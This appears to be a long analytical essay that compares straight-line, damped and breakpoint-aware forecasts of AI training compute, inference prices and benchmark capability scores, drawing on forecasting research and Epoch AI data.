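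*Causal Forces* (Armstrong and Collopy, 1993) compared the same forecasting rules with and without judgments about causal forces, and found that the judgments helped only when the force was clear. Armstrong and Collopy considered a force clear if they had independently agreed on it, neither felt unsure, and one of them gave the same answer three months later. In the 79 series that met these criteria, including the force reduced the median six-year error from 14.3 to 12.3 percent. In another 25 series, where the force was unclear, including it raised the error from 13.0 to 13.9 percent, a difference that was not statistically significant.

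The same paper compared Holt's method, which continues the recent trend undamped, with a forecast of no change. In the 84 series where the trend and the causal force agreed, Holt's error over six years was about half the no-change error. In the 20 series where they conflicted, Holt's error was about 10 percent larger than the no-change error. On four other data sets, including Chinese epidemics and US Navy staffing, Holt's long-range error was 1.6 to 2.2 times the no-change error when trend and force conflicted. Armstrong and Collopy concluded that forecasters should ignore a trend that conflicts with the causal forces.

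These results support projecting a trend when the causal forces act in the same direction. They don't show that the trend should be left undamped, because the comparison was with forecasts that had no trend.

### Classifying the forces behind AI compute

*Rule-Based Forecasting* (Armstrong, Adya and Collopy, 2001), a later account of the method, classifies the causal force on computer sales as growth because of rising incomes, better products and falling prices. By analogy, the force would be growth for training compute and decay for inference prices. In both cases it acts in the same direction as the trend, so the rules would extrapolate the trend almost in full.

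Another forecaster could reasonably classify the causal forces on training compute as opposing. If each larger training run costs more money and needs more electricity, resistance to the trend increases as it continues. According to Armstrong, Adya and Collopy, a forecaster who accepts both arguments and can't tell which is stronger should choose "unknown".

The choice matters a good deal. Take a series that stands at 1 and has grown 5× a year, and suppose that a straight line explains 90 percent of the variation in its logarithm. With no other warning signs, and leaving out the rules that adjust the starting level, the 1992 rules give roughly these forecasts for four years ahead:

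| Treatment | Forecast after four years |
|---|---|
| Straight line | 625 |
| Growth | 580 |
| Unknown | 320 |
| Opposing | 140 |
| Opposing, with the trend ignored | 1 |

The last row follows Armstrong and Collopy's simpler 1993 advice. A damped trend with a φ of 0.8 gives 45, so damping that much by default reduces a trend more than the 1992 rules do even when the trend conflicts with its causal forces.

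The classification also records only the direction of a trend. Two forecasters can agree that training compute will keep rising but disagree about whether it will rise fivefold or twofold a year. Both would classify the series as "growth", and the rules would then project the fivefold rate. Confusing direction with rate caused much smaller errors in most of the M1 series, which grew far more slowly.

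Splitting a series into parts and forecasting each one may reduce error. Armstrong, Adya and Collopy forecast British road deaths as traffic volume, which was rising, multiplied by deaths per distance driven, which was falling. Training compute could similarly be split into spending and operations per dollar. But errors in the parts multiply. On series for road deaths, injuries and accidents, splitting reduced error by 16 percent in the 150 forecasts that passed a prior check of whether the parts were predictable enough, and raised it by 42 percent in the 75 that failed.

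Causal forces can also change while the trend still looks strong. Armstrong and Collopy give the example of an epidemic, where more carriers first speed up the spread and immunisation later slows it. To use the classification well, a forecaster would have to anticipate such a change, and Gardner doubts that people can.

### Straight lines tested on technology costs

Other technologies offer a more direct test, since many have improved exponentially for decades. *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) uses a rolling-origin test to compare six formulas for predicting cost. Its data cover the yearly costs and production of 62 technologies, from chemicals to computer hardware, over 10 to 39 years each.

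Wright's law, under which cost falls by a fixed percentage each time cumulative production doubles, did best, slightly ahead of a generalised Moore's law, under which cost falls by a fixed percentage each year. The two are hard to tell apart because production tended to grow exponentially. Their predictions would diverge if production slowed, since Wright's law would then predict slower cost reductions.

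Errors grew steadily with the forecast horizon, with the square root of the logarithmic error rising by about 0.025 for each extra year. Using data to 2009, Nagy and colleagues forecast that home solar electricity would cost 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020 and 2 cents in 2030. They expected an error of a factor of about 2 for 2020 and more than 5 for 2030.

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, tested the straight line more closely on 53 technologies. They started each forecast from the latest cost and continued the average yearly percentage change of the previous five years. They made 6,391 forecasts this way, up to 20 years ahead.

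Their model has two sources of error. New shocks accumulate, and the measured slope is slightly wrong from the start. If the forecaster measures the slope over m yearly changes, the expected squared error τ years ahead is proportional to

τ + τ² ÷ m

The τ term comes from new shocks and the τ² ÷ m term from error in the estimated slope. With five yearly changes (m = 5), the sum rises from 1.2 at one year to 30 at ten years, so the typical error becomes five times as large. With 16 changes, the sum at ten years is only about 16. Actual squared errors grew with the horizon in much the same way, but they were roughly twice as large as this simple version predicts because cost changes in neighbouring years tended to be similar.

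Farmer and Lafond found no statistically detectable bias in forecasts up to 11 years ahead. Beyond that, progress was slightly slower than the straight-line forecast, though fewer technologies had records long enough to test. In M1, by contrast, linear trends overshot within 18 months. Farmer and Lafond's forecasts also improved with longer records, up to the 16 changes tested in detail, so older data remained useful even though some series contained clear breaks.

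The sample favours the straight line, though, because Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and removed 13 whose costs had not fallen significantly over the full record. An early forecaster couldn't have known which ones to remove. Farmer and Lafond tested costs, and their exploratory work suggests that production departs from exponential growth more often than costs do. Their results therefore apply better to inference prices than to training compute, which is a quantity rather than a cost.

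### Solar power, airspeed and nuclear power

Solar power is the best-known case of forecasters expecting growth to level off too early. The International Energy Agency publishes projections in its yearly *World Energy Outlook*. The Astral Codex Ten blog essay *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* describes a chart by A.E. Hoekstra that compares a series of these projections with actual solar installations. Each new edition started from a higher level and again projected that installations would level off, but they kept growing. A forecaster who heavily damps a persistent trend and starts again from the latest value each year will make the same kind of error.

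But extending a straight line did badly on solar power too. Farmer and Lafond calculated that solar would supply 20 percent of energy consumption by 2027 if its past growth continued. They contrasted this with an optimistic IEA scenario in which solar panels supply 16 percent of electricity in 2050. In late 2026, solar still supplies far less than 20 percent of the world's energy. Its growth lasted longer than the IEA's projections implied, but did not continue at its earlier rate.

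Airspeed records eventually stopped rising. Astral Codex Ten describes three or four generations of engine, each of which improved until it neared its physical limits. A better engine replaced each generation except the last, which reached about 3,500 km/h, because nobody had enough reason to pay for a successor. Extending the earlier trend in a straight line would have overshot by more every year after that. But a forecaster who expected records to stop rising for good as propellers neared their limit would have missed the jet engine. Knowing the limits of the existing engines was not enough to predict the final stop, because it depended on money as well as physics.

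Nuclear power shows how a judgment about causes can fail. In Farmer and Lafond's data, the cost of nuclear electricity rose by about 14 percent a year on average over 20 years, although technical products are usually expected to get cheaper to make. US cost forecasts were too low by roughly a factor of three for several decades. Anyone who classified the causal force as decay, meaning that it pushes costs down, would have treated the rising trend as contrary to that force and forecast no change, which would also have been too low.

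### How much to discount a measured slope

The technology tests qualify the competition result but don't contradict it, because neither Nagy and colleagues nor Farmer and Lafond tested a damped trend. Mild damping might still have improved their forecasts, though how much it could have helped depends largely on how noisy the data were.

Suppose that growth really is constant, averaging μ a year on a logarithmic scale, with yearly shocks of typical size K. A forecaster who measures the slope over m years can reduce the expected squared error by multiplying it by

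μ² ÷ (μ² + K² ÷ m)

This multiplier is small when shocks are large compared with growth, and it approaches 1 as the record gets longer. For typical yearly M4 series, Castle and colleagues put growth at 3 percent and shocks at 6 percent. In Farmer and Lafond's data, faster-improving technologies had larger shocks, and a technology improving by 10 percent a year typically had shocks of nearly 10 percent.

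| Series | Best multiplier, 5 years of data | Best multiplier, 16 years of data |
|---|---|---|
| Typical yearly M4 series | 0.56 | 0.80 |
| Technology improving 10% a year | 0.84 | 0.95 |

With a short, noisy business series, the best forecast cuts the slope almost in half, which is close to what the Theta method does. With 16 years of data on a steadily improving technology, the best cut is about 5 percent. Much of the benefit of damping in the competitions could therefore disappear for a long technology series with little noise.

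The calculation assumes that growth never changes, so it covers only damping that offsets noise. Damping for an expected slowdown needs separate evidence of what will slow growth and when. The IEA's projections got the timing wrong. Solar growth had to slow eventually, but it did not do so in the years when the IEA projected it would level off.

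## Training compute since 2012 against each rule

Training compute has the longest record of the four AI series. The faster trend that OpenAI described in 2018 seemed to stop soon afterward. This looks like a strong case for damping, but it depends heavily on how a forecaster counts the compute of one program, AlphaGo Zero. A slower trend has held since 2020, which looks like a strong case for a straight line.

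### Estimating undisclosed compute

Counting operations and multiplying chip time by chip speed give similar estimates of training compute when a developer publishes enough detail. OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, an updated version of its 2018 post, used both methods on AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. Counting operations gave 4.7 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, and chip time gave 5.0 × 10¹⁷ FLOP.

For less open developers, Epoch AI may have to estimate training compute from leaks, an engineer's remarks on a podcast or the size of a data centre, according to Our World in Data's *Notable AI models*. If even those are missing, Epoch AI can use benchmark scores. For each benchmark, it fits a curve relating compute to score across models with known compute, then uses the curve to estimate the compute of a model whose compute is undisclosed from that model's score.

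This last method assumes that the model gets about as much performance from each operation as the models on the curve. If the model's developer has found a way to reach the same score with less compute, the estimate will be too high. A series containing many such estimates could keep rising after actual compute had levelled off.

The estimates also leave out the experiments that precede a final training run. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) notes that developers often train a system several times to choose its settings, but that papers often don't report these runs.

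### How the choice of models changes the slope

Epoch AI's database covers thousands of models, and a forecaster has to decide which to include in the trend. The broadest common choice is "notable" models, which include those that improved on the state of the art, attracted many citations or cost over a million dollars to train. Narrower choices are models that were among the ten largest at release, or only those that set a record.

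The first five rows below come from Epoch AI's 2024 analysis and the last two from Sevilla and colleagues, with doubling times converted to yearly growth. AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero are DeepMind programs that play Go.

| Models counted | Period | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| All notable models | 2010 to May 2024 | 4.1× |
| Ten largest at release | 2010 to May 2024 | 5.3× |
| Ten largest at release | 2018 to May 2024 | 4.2× |
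| Notable language models | June 2017 to May 2024 | 9.5× |
| Ten largest language models at release | Mid-2020 to May 2024 | 5.0× |
| Record-setting models, with AlphaGo Master and Zero | 2016 to 2022 | 2× |
| Record-setting models, without them | 2016 to 2022 | 3× |

Training compute for language models grew 9.5× a year because they started small and caught up with the largest AI systems around 2020. Someone who projected that rate forward would have assumed that this catch-up growth would continue after the gap had closed. Over four years, compute growing 9.5× a year ends up 13 times as large as compute growing 5× a year from the same starting point.

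The record-setting series is sensitive to individual models. It contains few of them, and two very large ones near its start make later growth look slow. Sevilla and colleagues advise against fitting trends to records for this reason. A series of the largest few models is less sensitive. When Epoch AI varied the number of models from 5 to 20, estimated growth since 2010 stayed between 5.2× and 5.4× a year. Fitting only OpenAI's five flagship GPT models gave 10.9×, with a 90 percent interval from 4× to 63×.

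### The 2018 trend and AlphaGo Zero

OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018) reported, from only 15 systems, that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, or grown about 11.5× a year. AlphaGo Zero, from October 2017, used more than 300,000 times as much compute as AlexNet.

OpenAI thought it would be a mistake to be confident that the trend would end soon. The largest runs used hardware costing only millions of dollars, while the world spent about a trillion dollars a year on hardware. Two months later, Carey (2018) argued in *Interpreting AI compute trends* that experiments growing this fast would soon cost too much for the trend to last. A forecaster in 2018 therefore had published reasons to expect either more growth or a slowdown.

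OpenAI published GPT-3 in May 2020, 31 months after AlphaGo Zero. That is 9.2 doublings on the 2018 trend, which implied a model trained with about 590 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero. GPT-3 used only 1.5 times as much, according to an estimate by Alex Lyzhov that Sevilla and colleagues cite. The 2018 trend was almost 400 times too high, an error of −2.6 OOM. A damped trend with a φ of 0.8 a year would have forecast 75-fold growth, which is still 50 times too high. A forecast of no growth would have been much closer, too low by a factor of 1.5.

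AlphaGo Zero was unusual, though, because it used most of its compute to play simulated games for training data. Epoch AI left it and AlphaGo Master out of its preferred frontier trend for this reason. The estimates behind Lyzhov's comparison put AlphaGo Zero at about 2 × 10²³ FLOP. Epoch AI's more recent list of notable models gives 6.5 × 10²⁰, about 300 times less. The most likely explanation is that the newer figure includes only the operations that updated the model, not those used to play the games.

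On the newer figures, GPT-3 used about 480 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero, close to the projected 590 times. That match is mostly luck, because OpenAI's steep slope depended on the older, higher figure for AlphaGo Zero. A consistent test needs a slope calculated from the newer figures. The largest model on the newer list as of May 2018 is an image classifier, ResNeXt-101 32x48d, at 8.7 × 10²¹ FLOP. Growth from AlexNet to that model averaged 5.8× a year. Continuing at that rate until GPT-3's release gives a 38-fold increase over ResNeXt-101 32x48d, and the actual increase was 36-fold.

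The apparent collapse of the compute trend after 2018 thus comes largely from counting the games AlphaGo Zero played in training. Those games used chips and cost money, so it is reasonable to count them. But GPT-3's training involved no such games, so the two models' compute totals measure different things.

### Growth since 2020

Estimates of growth in training compute since 2020 have stayed close to 5× a year as new models have appeared. Epoch AI found 5.0× for the largest language models up to May 2024. Its *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* estimated 4.8× for frontier models, and the dashboard from November 2026 still gives 5×.

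Epoch's 2024 analysis also allows a test on models released after it. It recommended a baseline of 4× to 5× growth a year. The largest model it covered was Google's Gemini Ultra, at 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP in December 2023. Growth at those rates from there gives 4.5 to 6.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP by July 2025, when xAI released Grok 4, which Epoch AI estimates used 5 × 10²⁶. Damping the same rates with a φ of 0.8 gives about 3 × 10²⁶, which is fairly close but clearly less accurate.

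Training compute has followed a different trend for the best models than for the largest ones. GPT-5 probably used less training compute than its predecessor GPT-4.5, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). Earlier GPT generations had each used about 100 times as much as the one before. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* calculates that GPT-5 would have needed about 10²⁷ FLOP to continue that pattern. That is roughly five times Epoch's estimate for GPT-4.5.

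OpenAI could use less compute because of new techniques for post-training, the stage after a model's initial training on large amounts of data. Epoch AI estimates that these techniques cut the initial training needed for a given performance roughly tenfold. Post-training had typically taken about a hundredth as much compute as initial training, so developers could multiply it many times without greatly raising the total. Once post-training makes up a large share of the total, further growth raises the total almost as fast as before. Epoch AI therefore expected GPT-6 to use more compute than GPT-4.5, but was unsure how long the return to the earlier trend would last.

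This shift affects any forecast that uses compute as a proxy for capability. In the two and a half years after GPT-4, most state-of-the-art models used less than three times its compute, or growth of under 1.6× a year. Over nearly the same period, the largest known training run grew 24-fold. Compute growth therefore slowed sharply among the best models but stayed close to the old trend among the largest.

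There is little evidence about training runs since Grok 4. An Epoch AI overview that includes polling data from July 2026 still lists Grok 4 as the largest known training run. If the record had grown 5× a year, it would have reached about 2.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP by then. The lack of a known new record could be due to secrecy as easily as a slowdown, because developers may have trained larger models without disclosing enough for an estimate.

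At the 5× a year shown on the November dashboard, training compute would have grown about 60,000-fold from January 2020 to November 2026, not the 10,000-fold that Epoch AI reports. The reported total fits a series whose newest well-measured models date from about late 2025. These figures show no sign that growth in training compute has sped up, even though the ECI has risen faster since September 2024.

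### The three rules from 2018, 2020 and 2023

The table applies the rules to the largest known training run. Each forecast starts from the largest model at the origin and gives growth as a multiple of that model's compute. The straight line continues average growth since AlexNet, and the damped trend starts from the same rate with a φ of 0.8 a year. The first row uses OpenAI's published growth rate and the higher estimate for AlphaGo Zero, and all other figures use the newer Epoch AI list.

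| Forecast | Actual growth | Straight line | Damped trend | Breakpoint-aware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 to GPT-3, counting AlphaGo Zero's games | 1.5× | 590× | 75× | 590× |
| 2018 to GPT-3, newer list | 36× | 38× | 14× | 38× |
| 2020 to GPT-4 (March 2023) | 68× | 133× | 26× | 133× or 1.5× |
| 2020 to Grok 4 (July 2025) | 1,600× | 7,700× | 117× | 7,700× or 2.2× |
| 2023 to Grok 4 (July 2025) | 24× | 50× | 15× | 41× |

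Damping was most accurate in the first row, although its forecast was still useless, and from 2023, by a small margin. The straight line was most accurate in the other three comparisons. Its advantage was largest over five years, when the damped forecast was 14 times too low and the straight line was about five times too high.

Breakpoint-aware extrapolation did not help in 2018. OpenAI's updated analysis found that compute had doubled about every two years until a break around 2012. OpenAI's trend started after that break, so this rule gives the same forecast as the straight line.

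The two breakpoint-aware values for 2020 differ in whether AlphaGo Zero's training compute includes its self-play games. With the games included, growth appears to have slowed to about 1.2× a year after October 2017. Lyzhov argued in 2021 that growth had stalled, and anyone who projected that slower trend would have missed almost all of the increase that followed. Without the games, there is no slowdown, and the forecast is the same as the straight line. The 2023 value is based on a break in 2018, near the date that Epoch AI later estimated for a slowdown among the ten largest models. It is slightly more accurate than the straight line, partly because the break was chosen with hindsight.

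Outside the first row, the straight line was always too high and the damped trend always too low. Damping less, with a φ of 0.9, would have been more accurate than either in the last three comparisons, with forecasts of 56×, 710× and 27×. In the forecast from 2018 on the newer list, it would have given 22×, which is still less accurate than the straight line. These results suggest that a φ of 0.8 damps training compute too much, but all five comparisons begin or end with GPT-3 or GPT-4, so they are far from independent.

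Changing the set of models can also reverse the result for 2020. The growth rate measurable then was 6.9× a year among the ten largest models and 3.2× among all notable models. From the first rate, the damped forecast for GPT-4 is 36-fold growth and the straight-line forecast is 220-fold, so damping comes closer to the actual 68-fold. From the second, the straight line comes closer, with 26-fold against 9-fold for damping. Because damping lowers the forecast, it helped with the first rate, which was too high, and hurt with the second, which was too low.

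The scoring date matters just as much, because records rise in jumps and the table scores forecasts on the days when new records appeared. In February 2023, a month before GPT-4, the largest known model had used about nine times as much training compute as GPT-3. On that date the straight line from 2020 would have been 14 times too high and the damped trend about three times too high, so the damped trend would have been more accurate.

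Even the GPT-4 comparison is less certain than it appears in the table, because the damped and straight-line forecasts differ by only a factor of five, which is well within the uncertainty in GPT-4's estimated compute.

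## Falling prices for running AI models

Developers publish their inference prices, so analysts don't have to estimate them from leaks or chip counts. Yet analysts disagree more about how fast these prices fall than about how fast compute grows. Their estimates of the decline range from about 10 percent a year to 900-fold a year, depending on which models they compare and whether they measure the price per token or per finished task.

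### How to build a price series

Epoch AI builds each price series from the cheapest model so far to reach a fixed benchmark score, then fits a straight line to the logarithm of the prices. The table shows one series from Epoch's 2025 study, for models that reach GPT-4's score of 33 percent on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice exam in PhD-level physics, chemistry and biology. Guessing would score 25 percent.

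| Date | Cheapest model at 33 percent or above | Score | Price per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 March 2023 | GPT-4 | 33% | $37.50 |
| 6 November 2023 | GPT-4 Turbo | 50% | $15.00 |
| 26 February 2024 | Mistral Large | 36% | $6.00 |
| 4 March 2024 | Claude 3 Haiku | 33% | $0.50 |
| 10 May 2024 | Gemini 1.5 Flash | 39% | $0.13 |
| 13 December 2024 | Phi 4 | 53% | $0.12 |

The fitted line falls 40-fold a year, but two thirds of the actual decline, measured on a logarithmic scale, came in eleven weeks between February and May 2024. The price hardly changed after that.

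The sharpest drop also depends on Claude 3 Haiku, which barely qualified. It scored exactly 33 percent, and Epoch's scores on this benchmark have a standard error of about 3 points. If Haiku had scored one point lower, Mistral Large would have remained the cheapest qualifying model until mid-April.

Epoch built similar price series for several performance levels on each of six benchmarks. Prices fell by between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, with a median of 50-fold. The fastest declines all started after January 2024, and the median rose to 200-fold when Epoch dropped the earlier data. All but one of the series contain only four to seven models, so a single cheap release can change the slope a lot.

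### Newer estimates

Most later estimates are lower. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, calculated the cost of a whole benchmark run by multiplying each model's token price by the number of tokens it used, which let them include reasoning models. From April 2024 to November 2025, the cost of reaching a given score fell 5.3-fold a year on GPQA Diamond, 11.7-fold on a set of competition mathematics problems and 4.7-fold on a software engineering benchmark. With only 13 data points, the 90 percent interval for the software engineering estimate includes a price increase.

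Epoch's newest estimate is that prices fall 13-fold a year. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) tracked the lowest cost of reaching given scores on five benchmarks. Costs fell 16- to 19-fold a year in mathematics and 7- to 10-fold in games such as chess. *What Happens When the Cost of Intelligence Drops 100x* (August 2026), from the software company CatalystNeuro, estimates that the cost of a given level of capability falls faster, by about 30-fold a year, and that the decline is accelerating.

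Broader surveys of the market show much slower declines. For *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) collected 21,024 posted prices and calculated two indices. One compares each model's price only with its own price a month earlier, as statistical agencies do for software, and the other adjusts for the quality of the models on sale. In *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, Du (2026) estimated that prices halve every 1.10 years for economy models and every 1.55 years for mid-tier ones.

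| Estimate | What it prices | Fall per year |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 2025 | Tokens from the cheapest non-reasoning model at a given score | 50× (median) |
| CatalystNeuro | Tasks at a given capability | 30× |
| Roodman and Bye | Questions, by the cheapest route to a given score | 13× |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Benchmark runs on the most cost-effective models | 5× to 12× |
| Zhu, quality-adjusted | Tokens, across models on sale | 2.1× |
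| Du | Tokens, by market tier | 1.6× to 1.9× |
| Zhu, same model | Tokens from an unchanged model | 1.1× |

### Why the estimates disagree

Much of the gap comes from the choice of models. Gundlach and colleagues found that developers rarely change the price of an existing model. An index that tracks each model's own price over time therefore misses nearly all of the decline. At the other extreme, a series of record-low prices leaves out every model that sold for more. When Gundlach and colleagues included all models instead of only the most cost-effective ones, their estimate of the yearly price decline on GPQA Diamond fell from 5.3-fold to 3.8-fold.

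The rate of decline also depends on how recently a model first reached the capability level. Roodman and Bye found that costs initially fall at a rate of 75-fold a year, but that the rate slows to 4.7-fold two years later. They suggest that developers can briefly charge a premium for a new capability until competitors catch up. Gundlach and colleagues found a similar contrast on GPQA Diamond, with a yearly decline of 31-fold in the highest-scoring group and 1.7-fold in the lowest. A study that covers mostly newly reached levels will therefore report faster declines.

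Part of the decline comes from thinner profit margins. To estimate how much, Gundlach and colleagues looked at open-weight models, which should sell at close to cost because any company can host them. On GPQA Diamond, prices for open-weight models fell 4.6-fold a year, close to the 5.3-fold for all models. Removing the effect of cheaper chips left 3.2-fold, which they attribute to better algorithms. On the mathematics problems, the algorithmic part was almost the same, but prices fell much more slowly for open-weight models (4.7-fold) than for all models (11.7-fold), so competition may have played a larger part.

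Providers can't keep cutting prices indefinitely by accepting smaller margins. *AI Token Futures Market* (2026) argues that providers with spare capacity have been selling below marginal cost to win customers, in which case prices could rise again. Epoch's 2025 study found no clear evidence that shrinking margins explained the price declines. If margins did contribute, a forecaster would have a reason to damp that part of the trend but not the part due to algorithmic progress.

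Tuning models to benchmarks can make prices appear to fall faster than they do. If a developer trains a small model on material that resembles the test, the model may match GPT-4's score without matching its general ability, and the series will show a price cut that users don't get. Zhu tested the effect of this contamination by removing the benchmarks flagged for it. The ranking of models hardly changed, but the quality-adjusted index moved by 0.49 log points a year, compared with a total decline of 0.73. An index can be badly off even when the ranking is sound, because it depends on how far apart the models are.

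### Price per token and cost per task

The cost of a task is the price per token times the number of tokens the model uses. For the non-reasoning models in Epoch's 2025 study, measuring cost per task instead of price per token made little difference. In the most extreme of six comparisons, the price per token fell 400-fold a year and the cost of running the benchmark fell 200-fold.

According to Zhu, reasoning models' token use rose faster than token prices fell, and the price of a completed task stopped falling over the period for which data exist. This is the clearest sign of a slowdown in the 2026 data, but it conflicts with CatalystNeuro's thirtyfold decline in price per task. The difference is again most likely due to the choice of models, since Zhu's index covers the range on sale and buyers don't always choose the cheapest model that can do the job.

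The number of tokens needed to reach a given result can also fall. gu-log's *AI Inference Costs Drop 5-10x Every Year* (2026), a summary of Epoch data, reports that OpenAI's o4-mini used 43 million tokens in April 2025 to solve about 27 percent of a set of hard mathematics problems. Eight months later, GPT-5.2 got the same score with 5 million.

Meanwhile, the best available model is getting more expensive to run. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the cost of running frontier models on benchmarks rises between 3-fold and 18-fold a year, because the models are larger and reason for longer. On GPQA Diamond, about half of the measured progress among the most cost-effective models disappears when the cost of the run is held constant. A forecast that the price of today's capability will fall can therefore be correct even if people who always use the newest model pay more. Total spending also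 depends on how much people use the models. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the value of OpenAI researchers' coding-agent use has recently doubled about every month.

### Forecasts from early 2024

The GPT-4 price series gave forecasters little data. The table gives one-year forecasts from three dates. Each forecast starts from the latest price at that date and uses the slope measured up to then. The damped trend uses a damping factor φ of 0.8 a year.

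| Forecast origin | Measured fall per year | Straight line | Damped trend | Actual price a year later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 January 2024 | 4.1× | $3.70 | $4.90 | $0.12 |
| 1 March 2024 | 6.3× | $0.95 | $1.40 | $0.12 |
| 5 March 2024 | 25× | $0.02 | $0.04 | $0.12 |

From the first two dates, both rules forecast prices that were far too high, and damping made the error worse. Then Claude 3 Haiku came out, and the measured rate of price decline quadrupled within a week. The straight line now fell too steeply, so damping gave the better forecast.

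Breakpoint-aware extrapolation would have given the same forecasts as the straight line, because no test can find a break in two to four points. A forecaster who assumed that Haiku was a one-time drop and kept the earlier 6.3-fold rate would have forecast $0.08, which was closer than either rule's forecast, but nothing in the data at the time justified that assumption.

### Forecasts from early 2025

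By January 2025 the same series had six points and a downward slope of 40-fold a year. Extending that slope from $0.12 gives a price of $0.003 a year later, while a damped trend gives $0.006. Projecting only the trend since May 2024, when the price levelled off, gives about $0.11.

Epoch's 2025 study ends too early to score these forecasts, but later work allows a rough check. The 4.7-fold rate that Roodman and Bye found for two-year-old levels implies a price of about $0.03, and the 1.7-fold rate for the lowest GPQA Diamond scores implies about $0.07. The straight-line forecast fell much too fast by either figure. Damping at 0.8 reduced the error, but the forecast still fell too fast, and the recent trend did about as well or better.

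A newly reached level behaved very differently. Roodman and Bye estimate that a reasoning model OpenAI released in January 2025 could score 75 percent on GPQA Diamond for 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna scored as well for $0.0004, a 725-fold drop. No earlier prices existed at this level, so a forecaster would have had to borrow a rate from other levels, such as those in Epoch's study of March 2025:

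- Continuing the median rate of 50-fold a year for 18 months gives a 350-fold drop, half the actual one.
- Damping that rate with a φ of 0.8 gives an 86-fold drop, about an eighth of the actual one.
- Using only data since January 2024, as a breakpoint-aware forecaster might, gives 200-fold a year and a 2,800-fold drop, four times the actual one.

The straight-line forecast is the most accurate here, but this is a single, unusually dramatic example. At Roodman and Bye's average of 13-fold a year, costs would fall only 47-fold in 18 months, and the damped forecast would be the closest of the three. In November 2024, the investment firm a16z suggested that the rate of decline might slow. It did slow for capability levels that models had reached long before, but not for this one.

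### Old levels slow down while new ones fall

Between May and December 2024, the price of matching GPT-4's score on GPQA Diamond fell by 8 percent, while the price of matching GPT-4o's score of 53 percent fell from $7.50 to $0.12. By December, Phi 4 was the cheapest model at both levels. Once the cheapest models on the market can reach a given score, the price of that score can fall further only if the market's lowest prices fall. A score that only premium models can reach starts at a much higher price, so it has more room to fall.

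Damping can therefore suit the price of one fixed level even when technical progress hasn't slowed. Roodman and Bye's figures suggest how strong the damping should be. The annual decline slows from 75-fold (1.88 OOM) to 4.7-fold (0.67 OOM), or 36 percent of the initial rate, over two years. If the rate shrinks by a constant fraction each year, φ is 0.6, which is stronger damping than the 0.8 used above. The cost then falls about 220-fold in the first two years, compared with 5,600-fold if the initial rate continued.

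Splicing together the price series of successive levels hides this slowdown. An analyst who follows GPT-4's level until GPT-4o appears in May 2024, then switches to GPT-4o's level and multiplies the two declines, gets an 18,000-fold drop in 21 months, although the price of GPT-4's level fell only about 310-fold. The analyst measures only the steep early part of each decline by always switching to a newly reached level. Averages across many levels, such as the 13-fold figure, have a milder version of the same problem, because new levels keep replacing old ones in the data.

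A forecaster therefore has to decide which price the question is about. A company planning to run today's models for the next three years should expect smaller savings each year. But someone forecasting how fast prices will fall for a capability first reached in 2028 has no reason to damp the trend for age, because that decline will only just be starting.

The age of a capability level doesn't fully explain how fast its price falls. The price of GPT-4-level performance fell fastest between late February and May 2024, about a year after GPT-4's release, and Epoch found that declines sped up after January 2024 even at levels that models had reached earlier. A forecast made on 1 January 2024 would have been worse with a φ of 0.6 than with 0.8 or no damping. If capability progress slowed, models would reach new levels less often, so more of the levels in the data would be old and the average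 price decline would also slow.

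## Benchmark scores and the length of tasks AI agents can complete

Training compute is measured in operations and prices in dollars, but capability has no natural unit. Researchers have to build a scale before anyone can extrapolate capability, and the measured speed of progress depends partly on the scale they choose.

### Floors, ceilings and leaked questions

A benchmark has a floor as well as a ceiling, and it can't separate models that fall below the floor. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, the paper behind the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) point out that GPT-2 was much more capable than GPT, but both of these early OpenAI models would score zero on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems.

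The usable range of benchmark scores is often narrower than 0 to 100 percent, because guessing earns points on multiple-choice tests and mistakes in the answer key can keep even a perfect model below 100. Leaked test questions also inflate scores, and extrapolating those scores carries the false gain into the forecast. The same leaks can exaggerate falls in the price of reaching a given score.

### How the ECI joins many tests

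The ECI borrows from item-response theory, the statistics behind many standardised exams. Examiners use it to estimate the ability of each student and the difficulty of each question from the same set of answers. Ho and colleagues treat models as the students and whole benchmarks as the questions, because many developers publish only average scores. Their formula is:

score = σ(α × (C − D)), where σ(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−x)

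C is the model's capability and D is the benchmark's difficulty, measured on the same scale. When they are equal, the formula gives a score of 50 percent. The slope α is high if a benchmark's questions are all about equally hard, so that scores rise quickly once models reach that level of difficulty.

If a benchmark has a slope of 2 and models' capability rises by 0.55 a year, their yearly scores as they pass the benchmark's difficulty are 4, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 and 96 percent. Applying a damped trend with a φ of 0.8 when the score is 10 percent gives a forecast of 15 percent for the next year, but the actual score is 25 percent. Doing the same at 75 percent gives forecasts of 95 percent and then an impossible 111 percent. Capability grows at a steady rate throughout, so neither the early speed-up nor the later slowdown in scores is evidence about whether to damp the capability trend.

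Ho and colleagues fitted the formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. To fix the scale, they gave WinoGrande, an easy common-sense test, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On this scale, frontier capability rose in a straight line, by about 0.55 units a year (95 percent interval 0.45 to 0.67). The method did not force this result, because the fit uses neither release dates nor training compute. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, which anchor the ECI at 130 and 150, score 1.81 and 2.65 on this scale, so 0.55 units equal about 13 ECI points.

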